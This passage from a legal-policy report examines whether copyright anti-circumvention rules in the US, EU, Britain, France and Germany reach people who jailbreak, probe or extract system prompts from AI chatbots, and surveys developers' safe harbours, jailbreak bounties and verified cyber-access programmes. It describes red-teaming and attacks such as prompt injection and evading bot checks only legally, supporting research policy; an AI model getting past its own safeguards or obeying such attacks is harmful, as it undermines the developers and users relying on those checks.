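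OpenEvidence withdrew the suit in October 2025, before a judge had decided between the two sides, after Doximity, another medical technology company, bought Pathway. It did not give up its claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025), and intended to pursue them in a suit it had brought against Doximity that June. That suit also relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, according to *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection to Steal AI Trade Secrets*. OpenEvidence settled a third suit, against Veracity Health, in the autumn of 2025.

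The Doximity case went further. By February 2026 OpenEvidence had dropped its trade-secret claims, and Judge Richard Stearns let it proceed with claims of computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenEvidence, Doximity Advance Dispute Over AI Platform Access*. The outcome of the section 1201 claim is unconfirmed. The companies, including Pathway, told the court on 15 October 2026 that they had settled in principle (Manganis, 2026, *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle*).

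### Signs, gates and what lies behind them

Recent rulings on scraping, the automated copying of web pages, give a better idea of how judges might treat an AI safeguard. They depend on whether a barrier "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. The law was unsettled before these rulings. Jenner & Block's *Google’s Scraping Suit Highlights Section 1201’s Expansive Reach* describes longstanding splits over who may sue, what counts as a protection measure and what counts as circumvention.

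The publisher Ziff Davis accused OpenAI of ignoring its robots.txt files, which list the parts of a site that automated visitors should not access. Judge Sidney Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, dismissed the claim. He compared the files to a keep-off-the-grass sign and found that they do not control access, because a program can read the pages without supplying any information or completing any process. He added that even if the files did control access, OpenAI had not circumvented them, because ignoring an instruction does not disable it.

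A chatbot's safeguards fall between the sign and a locked gate. A system prompt that tells the model to avoid a subject is a written request, but the model usually obeys it. A filter withholds the answer whether or not the user cooperates. Judge Stein's first reason may do little to help someone who gets past a filter, because he distinguished a 2007 case in which a robots.txt file had actually stopped people from viewing archived pages. His second reason helps more, and it fits the Register's view that a jailbreak leaves the filter running.

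Two rulings in July 2026 concerned a stronger barrier, Google's SearchGuard, which uses CAPTCHAs and similar checks to keep automated programs away from search results. SerpApi, which sells data from those results, allegedly got past it by making its programs look like human visitors. Google sued SerpApi in California, and the court dismissed the suit on 20 July. According to Search Engine World's *In a Win for SEO’s and Webmasters, Googles’ SERPAPI “Scraping” Lawsuit Tossed*, the court held that SearchGuard cannot be an access control where the results behind it contain no copyrighted content. Google could try again over copyrighted material in the results, such as licensed images, but it would have to allege that the copyright owners had authorised SearchGuard to protect that material.

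Eleven days later, New York judge Paul Engelmayer let Reddit proceed against SerpApi and Perplexity, an AI search company, over Reddit posts that appear in Google's results. MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) reported that he found SearchGuard does control access. Shopifreaks' *Reddit’s DMCA case against SerpApi and Perplexity survives dismissal* (2026) attributes the different result to the contracts: Reddit's licence to Google names particular prohibited uses, whereas Google had asserted only that it holds licences in general. Judges assume at this early stage that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so Reddit still has to prove them.

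The California ruling favours people who test chatbots because it supports the disc licensors' point that a filter withholds answers rather than a copyrighted work. Microsoft avoids this problem by naming its own software as the copyrighted work, but it then has to show that the filter controls access to the software and not just to the output.

The New York ruling is less favorable to testers. The Register had reasoned that guardrails require no key because any user can type any request. But anyone can also visit Google without an account, and Judge Engelmayer still treated SearchGuard as an access control. Unlike a filter, a CAPTCHA makes the visitor complete a task. But many testers send their prompts automatically, and a tester who disguised her program as a human visitor to get past such a check would be doing roughly what Reddit accuses SerpApi of. The same may be true of someone who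 changes network addresses to escape a block, a practice on which the Register had little evidence.

### Why misusing a valid password is usually not circumvention

The Register followed district court rulings that distinguish bypassing an access control from using a valid login without permission. Pathway Medical cited two such rulings, *Egilman v. Keller & Heckman* (2005) in Washington, D.C., and *Power v. Connectweb* (2024) in Massachusetts.

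The distinction is a serious difficulty for Microsoft, whose case begins with the use of stolen keys that worked. Its lawyers may have foreseen this, because they also allege that the defendants' software manipulated requests to imitate genuine ones, which goes beyond presenting a valid key. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act fits the theft better, because liability under it depends on whether access was authorized.

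Pathway's lawyers used the same cases to defend the officer's account. They also relied on *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), in which a federal appeals court held that section 1201 does not naturally cover a measure that blocks one route to a work and leaves another open. OpenEvidence let anyone ask two questions a week without registering, so they argued that the officer could have sent the same prompts without an account. They cited the Register's 2024 view of adversarial prompting and argued that a failed attempt circumvents nothing. That last argument would matter a great deal to people who measure how well safeguards hold, because most of their attempts may fail. These arguments come from one side's brief, and the case ended before the court ruled on them.

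### Whether circumvention needs a link to infringement

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a section 1201 claim requires a connection to copyright infringement. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a maker of garage-door openers sued a rival whose remote control could open its customers' doors. The Federal Circuit ruled for the rival because people who open their own garage doors don't infringe copyright. It read section 1201 to require that the circumvention infringe copyright or make infringement easier, and Pathway adopted that reading.

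The Ninth Circuit refused to follow that decision in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). MDY sold a program that automatically played Blizzard's online game World of Warcraft, and Blizzard used software to detect and block such programs. The court found that players who used MDY's program broke Blizzard's terms but did not infringe its copyright. It still held MDY liable for trafficking, because the section protects access to a work and its text does not mention infringement. That work was the live game players reach through Blizzard's servers, not the code on their disks.

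This split could decide a good-faith tester's case. Her research probably infringes nobody's copyright, so under *Chamberlain* she would win even if a court thought she had bypassed a lock. She would lose that defence under *MDY*, and the Ninth Circuit covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. A hosted chatbot is also more like the online game in *MDY* than the garage door opener in *Chamberlain*. However, the *MDY* court left open whether fair use could be a defence to circumvention, and the Register thought the researchers' use would be fair. In New York, Judge Engelmayer did not have to choose between the two approaches, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026).

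### What a good-faith tester can infer

Most of these decisions favor a researcher who sends unusual prompts from an account in her own name. She uses a valid login, disables nothing and usually gets back text that nobody holds copyright in. The risk is higher if she tries to extract a system prompt, because that text may well be protected and a company has already sued over such an attempt. It is probably highest if she evades checks designed to block automated programs. Her motives may not help her much, since the definition of circumvention does not mention them.

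Her fear of being sued depends on how much she could lose as well as on her chances of winning. Suppose she sends 100,000 prompts, 1,000 of them get past a filter, and a court counts each of those 1,000 as an act of circumvention. At the rates Microsoft cited, she would owe between $200,000 and $2.5 million, although a judge can reduce the award for someone who had no reason to know she was breaking the law. OpenEvidence also asked the court to let it inspect Pathway's source code and internal messages and to order the destruction of any product derived from its secrets. A university's lawyers might well advise against a project because of such demands, even if they thought the copyright claim was weak.

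The suits also give supporters of a future exemption new evidence. In 2024, supporters could not show that Midjourney had invoked section 1201. They can now point to a company that has invoked it, over prompts typed into a chatbot. They still have no example from these suits of a developer suing a researcher under the section, or of a researcher giving up a project because of the cases.

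## European and British rules that make copyright locks give way

A US exemption lets a user break a digital lock but obliges nobody to help her. Under European copyright law, the user may not break the lock, even for a use that the law permits, but the rightholder may have to give her another way to make that use. For example, a library that wants to preserve an encrypted disc can ask the publisher for an unencrypted copy. If the publisher offers nothing, the state has to intervene.

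The European and British rules require copyright holders to open their locks, rather than giving immunity to people who break them. That looks more useful to people who test AI, who usually need access more than protection from lawsuits. But the duty has conditions that exclude most of what they want, and the authorities responsible for it have had little enforcement work.

### The conditions in Article 6(4)

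The duty comes from the European Union's *Directive 2001/29/EC* (2001), which member states had to write into their own law. Article 6 first requires them to prohibit circumvention by anyone who knows, or has reasonable grounds to know, what they are doing, and to prohibit trade in tools made mainly for circumvention. A lock here is any technology designed to prevent or restrict acts that the rightholder of a work has not authorised, provided the rightholder uses it to control use of the work, for example through access control, encryption or copying limits.

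Unlike the American definition, this one does not require the user to supply information or complete a process, so it may cover more safeguards, perhaps including rate limits. It still applies only to locks on works.

Article 6(4) then sets out when the rightholder must help. Voluntary measures, including agreements between rightholders and users, come first. If there are none, the state must take "appropriate measures" to ensure that the rightholder supplies the means of using the exception, but only to the extent necessary. Martin Prat, in a presentation on the article, described voluntary measures as the preferred way to resolve any tension between locks and exceptions. The directive does not specify who should decide disputes, and states have chosen ministers, regulators and courts.

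The duty covers only some exceptions, and only where national law contains them. These include copying by libraries and archives, copying for people with disabilities, uses for public security or legal proceedings, and non-commercial teaching and scientific research. The research exception would cover many academics who test AI but probably not a company that sells red-teaming. The duty does not cover quotation for criticism, news reporting or parody. States may choose whether to protect private copying in the same way. Martin Prat found it unclear whether the drafters left out some exceptions because locks did not threaten them or because they mattered less to member states.

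The user must also have legal access to the work already. Someone who has bought a disc can demand the means to use an exception, but Article 6(4) doesn't entitle anyone to the disc itself. This condition would matter most to an AI tester after a suspension. While her account is open, she can at least argue that she has legal access to whatever the service shows its customers, but she loses that argument when the developer closes the account.

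The last condition excludes most online services. The duty does not apply to works that the public can access under agreed contractual terms, from a place and at a time of their own choosing. These include streamed films, subscription databases and chatbots, to the extent that a chatbot offers its customers any protected work. The lock on such a service keeps its legal protection, so the user may not break it and the provider does not have to open it. When the EU adopted the directive in 2001, people still bought most films and music on discs. The exclusion has become more important as publishers have moved to subscriptions.

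A rightholder who provides access keeps some control over it, because locks applied under a voluntary agreement or a state's order have the same legal protection as any other. If a publisher gives a researcher a version that she can search but not copy, she may not break the lock on copying just because she would prefer a complete copy.

### Data mining without the on-demand carve-out

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) again allowed some of these claims against online services. It created exceptions for text and data mining (using computers to analyse digital text, sounds, images or data, usually in large amounts). Article 3 covers mining by research organisations and cultural heritage institutions for scientific research. Article 4 covers mining by anyone, for any purpose, unless the rightholder has opted out. The directive also has exceptions for digital teaching and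 for preserving cultural heritage.

Article 7 connects these exceptions to the older duty by listing which parts of Article 6(4) apply to them. According to *Summary Articles of Directive (EU) 2019/790*, from Ireland's Department of Business, Enterprise and Innovation, these are the first, third and fifth subparagraphs. The fourth, which contains the carve-out for on-demand services, was deliberately left out, since a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the start of the directive) calls for states to intervene for on-demand services too.

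Suppose a university subscribes to a database of journal articles, and the database blocks the bulk downloads that a researcher needs. The publisher could rely on the carve-out under the 2001 directive alone, but the 2019 directive requires the state to ensure that the researcher can mine the articles. The publisher also can't rely on its contract, because Article 7 makes contract terms unenforceable if they conflict with the exceptions for research mining, teaching or preservation. European Union lawmakers left rightholders free to choose the appropriate means of complying, so a separate interface for researchers might be enough.

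Article 3 also allows rightholders to protect the security and integrity of the networks and databases that hold the works, but only as far as necessary. A publisher could probably justify a limit on downloads that keeps its servers running, but not one so low that mining becomes impossible. This is one of the few tests in copyright law that would suit AI rate limits, though it applies only to people mining protected works.

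The researcher still needs lawful access. The European Copyright Society (2022), a group of copyright scholars, argued that states should interpret this condition flexibly and in line with fundamental rights, and warned them against adding restrictive conditions of their own. A flexible reading might help someone whose access is legal but whose contract forbids mining. It would be much harder to extend it to material that the rightholder has never offered to anyone outside the company.

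The European Union's mining exceptions give researchers less freedom with software than with other works. Article 3, which covers research mining, limits the general right to control copying but not the separate rights in computer programs. Article 4, which covers general mining, does limit program rights. A university that wants to mine software therefore has to rely on Article 4, but the software's owner can opt out of that exception, and Article 7 does not stop contract terms from overriding it. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The New Copyright Directive* (2019) concluded that the directive secures considerably less freedom to mine than it initially appears to, largely because of this opt-out.

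Britain left the EU without adopting these changes. It has its own exception for text and data analysis in non-commercial research, but kept the exclusion for on-demand services. When a database blocks mining, a researcher using it in Dublin therefore has a claim that a researcher in Belfast lacks.

### The right to study software, and the need for a copy

Computer programs have their own EU law, Directive 2009/24/EC, usually called the Software Directive, which replaced a 1991 directive. It restricts circumvention less than the general copyright rules do. States must act against people who circulate tools solely intended to get round a program's protection, or who hold such tools for commercial purposes, but the directive does not require states to prohibit circumvention itself. It also has no equivalent of Article 6(4), so it does not require anyone to open a lock on a program to let someone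 use a copyright exception.

The Software Directive gives users a right that reads as if it were written for AI testers. Under Article 5(3), a person who has the right to use a copy of a program may observe, study or test how it functions to work out the ideas and principles behind any part of it. She needs no permission, but she must do this while loading, displaying, running, transmitting or storing the program in ways she is entitled to. Article 8 voids contract terms that conflict with this right. This goes further than anything in section 1201, because a US exemption does not override contract terms.

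The leading case is *SAS Institute v World Programming*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2012. SAS Institute sold software for statistical analysis, and its customers wrote their own programs in the SAS language. World Programming built a rival product that could run those programs. To do so, it bought copies of a learning edition of SAS's software and studied how they behaved, without seeing or copying the source code. The licence, however, limited use of the learning edition to non-production purposes.

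The court held that copyright in a program does not protect what the program does, the language it uses or the format of its data files. It also held that SAS could not use the licence to stop a licensee from working out the program's underlying ideas through acts the licence covered, or through the loading and running needed to use the program, as long as the licensee did not infringe SAS's copyright. World Programming's purpose was commercial and directly opposed to SAS's interests. If the right covers a competitor, it should presumably also cover an academic who wants to publish a program's flaws.

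The judgment's limits matter just as much for AI. World Programming already had working copies, and SAS did not have to give it anything more. The judgment protected what World Programming could learn by using the program, but gave it no right to the source code. It also did not address bypassing a lock.

The right fits a downloadable model fairly well. A tester who runs one on her own computer has a copy, may run it and can study what it does. She could argue that a licence term against publishing test results or probing for flaws is void to the extent that it prevents this study. But her position is uncertain, because the Software Directive covers programs and no settled rule treats a model's weights as a program.

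Article 5(3) fits a hosted service badly, because the developer keeps the copy and runs it. A tester's lawyer could argue that the article refers to a right to use a copy and does not expressly require possession, so a paying subscriber might qualify. The developer would reply that she has bought a service and has no right to use any particular copy. The developer's reading seems closer to the text, which lists technical acts that a hosted user mostly does not perform. The tester does run the page or app that loads on her device, but testing that reveals little about the model.

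Even if she won this argument, Article 5(3) would allow her to study the program only through acts she is entitled to perform. It might override a contract term that bans testing, and perhaps a suspension that relied only on that term. It would not require the developer to switch off a filter, raise a rate limit or keep offering the model.

### Britain: ten complaints and no decision

In Britain, section 296ZE of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* lets a person send a notice of complaint to the Secretary of State, a government minister, if a lock prevents them from using one of the listed exceptions. A representative of a group of such people can also complain. The minister can order the copyright owner to show whether a voluntary arrangement exists and, if none does, to provide the means of using the exception. If the owner ignores the order, the complainant can sue for breach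 of duty.

The section excludes computer programs. It also excludes works supplied on demand under contract, except for accessible copies of books and similar works for people who cannot read ordinary print. The complainant must have lawful access to the work.

Under the Intellectual Property Office's *Guidance on the technological protection measures (TPMs) complaints process*, a user should first try to agree a solution with the copyright owner. The office has 10 working days to acknowledge a complaint. If the complaint is within scope, the office opens talks with the owner. If the talks fail, it publishes the complaint, and both sides have 30 working days to comment. Officials then advise the minister, who decides. The guidance sets no time limit for the talks or the decision.

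The minister may consider whether a suitable version is already available on reasonable terms, whether an order would place a large and disproportionate burden on business, and what the user could reasonably have expected when she got the work. These factors are sensible for an access dispute, and a developer asked for an unfiltered model would certainly raise the burden on its business. But no British decisions show how a minister would weigh them.

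Ten people or groups complained to the Secretary of State under section 296ZE between 31 October 2003, when the procedure began, and April 2020. None of the complaints qualified for consideration, according to the Intellectual Property Office's *Notices of complaint to the Secretary of State under s296ZE CDPA 1988* (2020). Nine concerned computer programs, and the office's earlier *Complaints to Secretary of State under s.296ZE* (2014) shows that all nine had arrived by August 2014. The only later complaint, from 2015, concerned works available on demand under contract.

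The one successful complaint was made in 2015, under a different and short-lived section on copying for personal use. The copyright owner agreed to a solution that satisfied the complainant, so the minister did not have to decide anything. The 2001 directive was meant to encourage voluntary settlements like this, but a single example is little evidence that the threat of an order works.

The procedure is still available but seems neglected. The office's guidance, updated in July 2026, still directs complaints to the Secretary of State for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, a post the government abolished in 2023.

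### France: a specialised regulator

A 2006 law created a French regulator for copyright locks, the Autorité de régulation des mesures techniques. Parliament later turned it into Hadopi, an authority best known for warning people who shared films and music illegally, according to an Assemblée nationale report. On 1 January 2022, Hadopi's work on locks passed to Arcom, which also regulates broadcasting, under *Décret n° 2021-1853 du 27 décembre 2021* (2021), published in the Journal officiel.

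The regulator can settle disputes when a lock restricts certain copyright exceptions or stops different products from working together. It can also give opinions and set rules, for example on the minimum number of private copies. Hadopi's list of exceptions included private copying, teaching, preservation by libraries and access for people with disabilities, but not testing a product for flaws.

VideoLAN, the association behind the free VLC media player, asked Hadopi for an opinion because it wanted its software to play all Blu-ray discs. *HADOPI Delivers Opinion on Interoperability of Blu Ray Protection* (Blocman, 2013) reports that Hadopi concluded the French exceptions for reverse engineering and decompilation did not allow VideoLAN to give users a tool for bypassing the discs' locks. Hadopi told VideoLAN to ask the rightholders for the technical information and to bring a dispute if they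 refused.

Hadopi added that VideoLAN should be able to obtain everything necessary for interoperability, including trade secrets, in return for appropriate payment. In its view, VideoLAN could then publish the information in VLC's source code unless the rightholders proved that this would seriously harm the security and effectiveness of the locks. This shows how far a duty to open might reach, with the burden of proof on the party that wants secrecy. But it was only an opinion, and it depended on a French interoperability rule that does not help someone who tests for bias. VideoLAN's chief executive accused Hadopi of avoiding the issue. Jacques Toubon, a member of the authority, replied that its opinion could not go beyond the law.

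Two later disputes show how the regulator decides. In May 2020 a customer of Molotov, an online television service, invoked the private copying exception to complain that he could not watch his cloud recordings of some channels offline. According to Hadopi's *Rapport d'activité 2020*, an investigator interviewed the parties but failed to conciliate. Hadopi rejected the complaint on 24 September.

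Hadopi's reasons resemble those an AI developer might give. It reasoned that cloud recording was new, that the risks of offline copies were hard to measure, and that an immediate order covering all recordings might burden the service disproportionately and weaken it. It also thought the customer still had the real benefit of the exception because he could watch his copies online. Both sides appealed to the Paris Court of Appeal, and the outcome is unconfirmed.

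The second dispute concerned software. Cosmos, an IT consultancy, was moving a client's data to a new server sold by the software company Sage when it encountered a technical password. It complained to Hadopi on 1 April 2021 that the password prevented the programs from working together. Hadopi's *Rapport d'activité 2021* records that an expert examined the system and found that the password did not protect a database or any other copyrighted work. Hadopi therefore ruled on 23 July that it had no power to hear the case.

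That decision is probably the closest European parallel to an AI access dispute. French law can treat an access code as a lock, but the statute, as published on WIPO Lex, protects locks on works "other than software". Cosmos faced a real barrier and had a practical reason to get past it. It went to a specialised regulator, which dismissed the case in under four months without considering whether the access was justified.

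### Germany: a claim in court

Section 95b of the German Copyright Act requires a rightholder who uses a lock to give users the means to use certain copyright exceptions. A user who does not get those means can sue the rightholder directly in the civil courts. Some associations can sue too, which spares individuals the cost. Withholding the means is also an administrative offence, with a fine of up to €50,000.

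A user who sues does not have to wait for a minister, as users in Britain do, and a judge can order the rightholder to act. But she has to start a case, and perhaps pay for it, before anyone examines her request. It is also harder than in Britain to find out how often users win, because the claims go to ordinary courts instead of a single office that can count them.

### Why so few people complain

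The narrow scope of the British procedure explains why every complaint failed, but not why there were so few. The section's exclusion of software did not deter nine complainants, who evidently did not know about it or hoped it would not matter. The Intellectual Property Office describes use of the procedure as "very limited".

The effort involved is a more likely explanation. Someone who wants one copy of one film has to contact the owner, document the attempt, complain and then wait without a deadline. In 2006, Britain's Gowers Review of Intellectual Property recommended an online complaint form to make this easier. Some users may break the lock instead, since the owner is unlikely to find out, and others may not know they can complain.

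Low use could also mean that voluntary arrangements work and few people need to complain. The British figures can't rule this out because they don't count problems that users and owners solved between themselves. But if the system worked well, one would expect at least some of the complaints that reached an authority to be valid. None of the ten British complaints was valid, and neither French complainant got the order requested.

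AI researchers might behave differently, because a university whose two-year project depends on a model has more reason to pursue a complaint than a person with one copy-protected disc, and it has lawyers. Those advantages would help with cost and delay but would not widen the scope of the law.

### Where a claim against a hosted AI model fails

Suppose a university researcher asks a developer to switch off a chatbot's filter so she can measure what the model would write without it. The developer refuses, and she relies on Article 6(4).

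She fails at the first step because she must identify a protected work whose use the filter restricts. The answer she wants does not exist yet. If the model writes it, probably nobody will hold copyright in it, since EU law protects only a human author's own intellectual creation. Cosmos had this difficulty too. A regulator that followed the same approach would dismiss her complaint without considering how valuable the research was or how dangerous an unfiltered model might be.

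She could borrow Microsoft's argument from its American lawsuit and name the provider's software as the work behind the filter, but then the exclusion of software would apply. The line between software and other works is not always clear. In *Nintendo v PC Box* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice applied the 2001 directive to video games because they combine a program with graphics and sound that deserve their own protection. A chatbot's interface may contain such elements, but the filter does not keep her from seeing them.

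Even if an authority accepted the software as the work, the researcher would have trouble naming the exception she needs. Article 6(4) helps people do things that would infringe copyright without an exception, such as copying an article for research. Sending a prompt and reading the reply copies little or nothing that belongs to the developer. Her research is lawful without an exception, so there is none for the developer to help her use. The on-demand carve-out would be a further obstacle, and it is the only one of these that the 2019 directive removes.

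The researcher has a better claim if she wants the system prompt. Copyright may well protect it, and she might need to copy it for her research, so she can point to both a protected work and an exception. But she doesn't meet the requirement of lawful access, because the developer lets her use a chatbot that follows the prompt but has never let her read it. Even a flexible interpretation of lawful access could hardly cover a document that its owner keeps secret from every customer.

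The same problem is worse for the weights. Analysing them by computer might count as data mining, if copyright or a related right protects them at all. But a researcher who can only send prompts has no lawful access to the weights, and Article 6(4) gives her no way to get it. A lawful copy would meet the access requirement, but she would then already have most of what she was asking for.

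## Developers' own promises and verified-access programmes

A researcher with no copyright claim against a hosted model can still test it if the developer agrees. Some developers promise not to sue people who look for flaws, and OpenAI and Anthropic also relax certain safeguards for users whose identity they have checked. A developer can do either without waiting for a court or a legislature, but it also sets the conditions and usually decides who has met them.

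### Seven companies in early 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They looked at what each company gave outside testers, such as a programme for researchers, a bug bounty (payments for reporting security flaws) or legal protection. They also looked at whether each company disclosed how it enforced its rules, gave reasons to users it accused of breaking them, and heard those users' appeals.

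OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the most about their methods, but only Google and Inflection gave users any reason for blocking a request. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had an appeals process, and no company did all three.

Legal protection was narrow. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta promised not to sue security researchers, but Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide alone whether someone had acted in good faith. Cohere allowed attacks on its model if the tester immediately reported any forbidden output, but made no legal promise. OpenAI extended its protection to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the study. The researchers had emailed OpenAI to ask how its usage policy treated research, but got no reply.

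The study's evidence on how these policies affected research is weaker, because it comes from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues. Some chose milder attacks than they wanted, or shared their findings only with friends. The researchers acknowledged that they had not heard from people who were too worried to start. Missing those people could make the problem look smaller than it was, but the people they did hear from were campaigning for change, which could make it look larger.

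### A promise not to sue and a promise not to ban

Longpre and colleagues drafted wording for the two safe harbours they wanted companies to adopt. The legal one would cover any good-faith tester who followed the company's rules for reporting flaws. The company would treat her access as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, not bring a circumvention claim against her, and waive any of its terms that forbade the work. If someone else sued her, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

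Under the technical one, the company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise her account, would not restrict research merely because the findings might hurt the company, and would restore an account it had closed by mistake. It would also offer an appeals process and a research access programme with independent review of proposals.

In return, the tester must stay within the systems the company has opened to testing, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. She must not disrupt the service or invade anyone's privacy. If she comes across other people's data, she must stop, report it and delete her copies.

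A company can apply the legal promise after it has seen what the tester did, but it has to decide whether to suspend her account while the suspicious requests are still arriving. The study therefore suggests that researchers register in advance, giving their affiliation, their timetable and the forbidden topics they plan to test. When a filter flagged an account, the company would look for a registration and, if it found one, check that the requests matched the plan, that the institution was recognised and that the researcher had not broken the reporting rules. If the company still suspended her, she could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer and within a fixed time such as 30 days.

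Universities or non-profits that vouched for researchers would be responsible for any misuse of the access they granted. The University of Michigan already had a similar role for Meta's social media data. The arrangement would spare the developer much of the vetting, but according to the study, a company could pick only a few partners or leave out its critics.

In March 2024 the authors released the study with the open letter that more than 350 people signed, and announced both on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website. That June, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) took the issue to Congress in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, pointing out that Congress encouraged companies to protect security research but did not yet do the same for AI safety research.

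### HackerOne's standard wording

In January 2026, HackerOne, which had supported the 2024 copyright exemption, published a ready-made promise for its customers to adopt. It lists *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre's group on how outsiders should report flaws in general-purpose AI, among the recommendations that shaped the text. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the promise was needed because the US Justice Department's policy of not prosecuting good-faith security researchers does not necessarily apply to all AI research.

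Under HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a company agrees not to sue good-faith testers or report them, even if they bypass its technical measures. The company also exempts their research, "on a limited basis", from conflicting terms of service. The protection covers tests for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which is broad enough to include bias research. It does not cover anyone who demands payment for their findings or copies the system to build a competing product.

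The wording has two gaps. It protects only research that the tester reports to the company, so it may not help someone who publishes her results without reporting them. The company also does not promise to keep a tester's account open, although the exemption from the terms of service removes the usual ground for closing it. An automated system might suspend the account long before anyone reads her report.

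HackerOne's advice to companies is stricter than the statement itself. HackerOne tells them not to decide alone whether a tester acted in good faith, and not to withdraw protection retroactively. But companies have to opt in to the AI safe harbour, whereas the older one for security research is on by default in new programmes.

It is unconfirmed whether any large AI developer has adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbour. HackerOne's announcement (2026) names no adopters. It lists Anthropic as a customer, but the AI safe harbour field is blank in the May 2026 record of Anthropic's bug bounty, which could mean that the company declined the safe harbour or never filled in the form. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also contains safe-harbour commitments.

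### What the companies' own terms cover

OpenAI comes closest to protecting people who test a model's behaviour. The November 2025 version of its security bounty extends safe harbour to "model issues research", though it pays nothing for jailbreaks. The bounty's rules override any conflicting agreement with OpenAI, which should help testers whose prompts break the usage policy. Testers must keep security flaws confidential until OpenAI authorises publication, which it aims to do within 90 days.

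Anthropic offers less protection, because it promises not to sue in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* but excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" from that policy. It invites people to email it about jailbreaks, but gives them no clear promise that it won't sue over how they found them. Anthropic decides "in our sole determination" who acted in good faith, although it generally presumes good faith if the tester follows its rules. If it changes the policy, the old version still applies to flaws already reported.

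OpenAI opened another public programme in March 2026, for safety problems that are not security flaws. It accepts, for example, reports of attacks that hijack a user's AI agent, if the attacks work at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). It also accepts reports of ways to evade account bans or get past controls on automated use. These methods are among those that carry the most risk under section 1201, so the company's invitation matters more for them than for ordinary prompts. The programme again excludes jailbreaks.

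Both companies pay for some jailbreaks, but only in private programmes. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward to $50,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of questions, against its biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for something similar and gives accepted testers free access to a version of the model with the same filters that ordinary users face. These programmes create a small contractual duty to open safeguards to testing.

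Both companies require a non-disclosure agreement. Participants in Anthropic's programme may say that it exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to disclose a jailbreak, even one the company has already fixed. They are also not allowed to describe the filters. This secrecy seems defensible for prompts that unlock information about biological weapons, but it also means that an academic who finds the filters weak can't warn the public without the company's consent.

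Current promises by Google, Meta and xAI are unconfirmed. For Google and Meta, the table below gives their older positions from the 2024 study, which did not cover xAI.

| Terms | Promise not to sue | Account protection | Scope | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne's AI safe harbour, if a company adopts it | Yes, and no reporting of the tester | Waives conflicting terms, but no promise to keep the account open | Any flaw or unintended outcome in the company's own AI | Company and tester should agree |
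| OpenAI's security bounty, 2025 | Safe harbour; exact wording unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Security flaws and "model issues research" | OpenAI authorises publication of security flaws; judge of good faith unconfirmed |
| Anthropic's disclosure policy, 2025 | Yes | None | Security flaws, not tests of model behaviour | Anthropic alone |
| Anthropic's jailbreak bounty, 2026 | None stated | None stated, but a free model for authorised tests | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Anthropic selects testers and judges results |
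| Google in 2024, per Longpre and colleagues | None beyond security research | No appeals process | Security flaws | Not stated |
| Meta in 2024, per Longpre and colleagues | For security and privacy flaws | No appeals process | Included extracting training data from Llama 2 | Meta alone |

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

A promise not to sue does not remove a model's filters, so OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes that loosen them for people who do cybersecurity work. They do this because a request to write attack code may come from someone defending her own network. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, OpenAI started its programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added further levels.

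OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes three levels of access in place by mid-2026. Ordinary users got GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Approved users got the same model with fewer obstacles to defensive work, such as analysing malicious software. A smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber, a separate version for tasks such as penetration testing (attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses).

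Individuals and organisations can both apply. OpenAI considers their identity, the risks, the intended use and their "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Paying more does not guarantee approval. Users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not pass access on to customers. OpenAI does not exempt approved users from data retention by default, so it may keep records of their work. The programme's terms and the applicant's declarations on the form become part of an organisation's contract with OpenAI, so a false declaration could be a breach of contract.

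An approved user who still gets blocked can send the details to customer support. OpenAI describes no appeal process for applicants it rejects.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real. Individuals can apply for it with a government photo ID and, if asked, a live selfie. Red Team Access adds penetration testing and the development of attack tools. It is open only to organisations, each with up to 75 approved users. Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

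The higher tiers require a lot of paperwork. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar credential needs, for Red Team Access, a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates and evidence of recent work. Every Red Team applicant must also confirm that it runs background checks and controls its staff's devices.

Some safeguards apply to everyone. Anthropic prohibits extortion and the mass destruction of data in every tier. In a letter to one member, Anthropic (2026) said it would keep blocking ransomware development whatever the member's status, and provided a form for contesting wrongly blocked requests. The programme changes only the cybersecurity filters, so the biology filters still apply.

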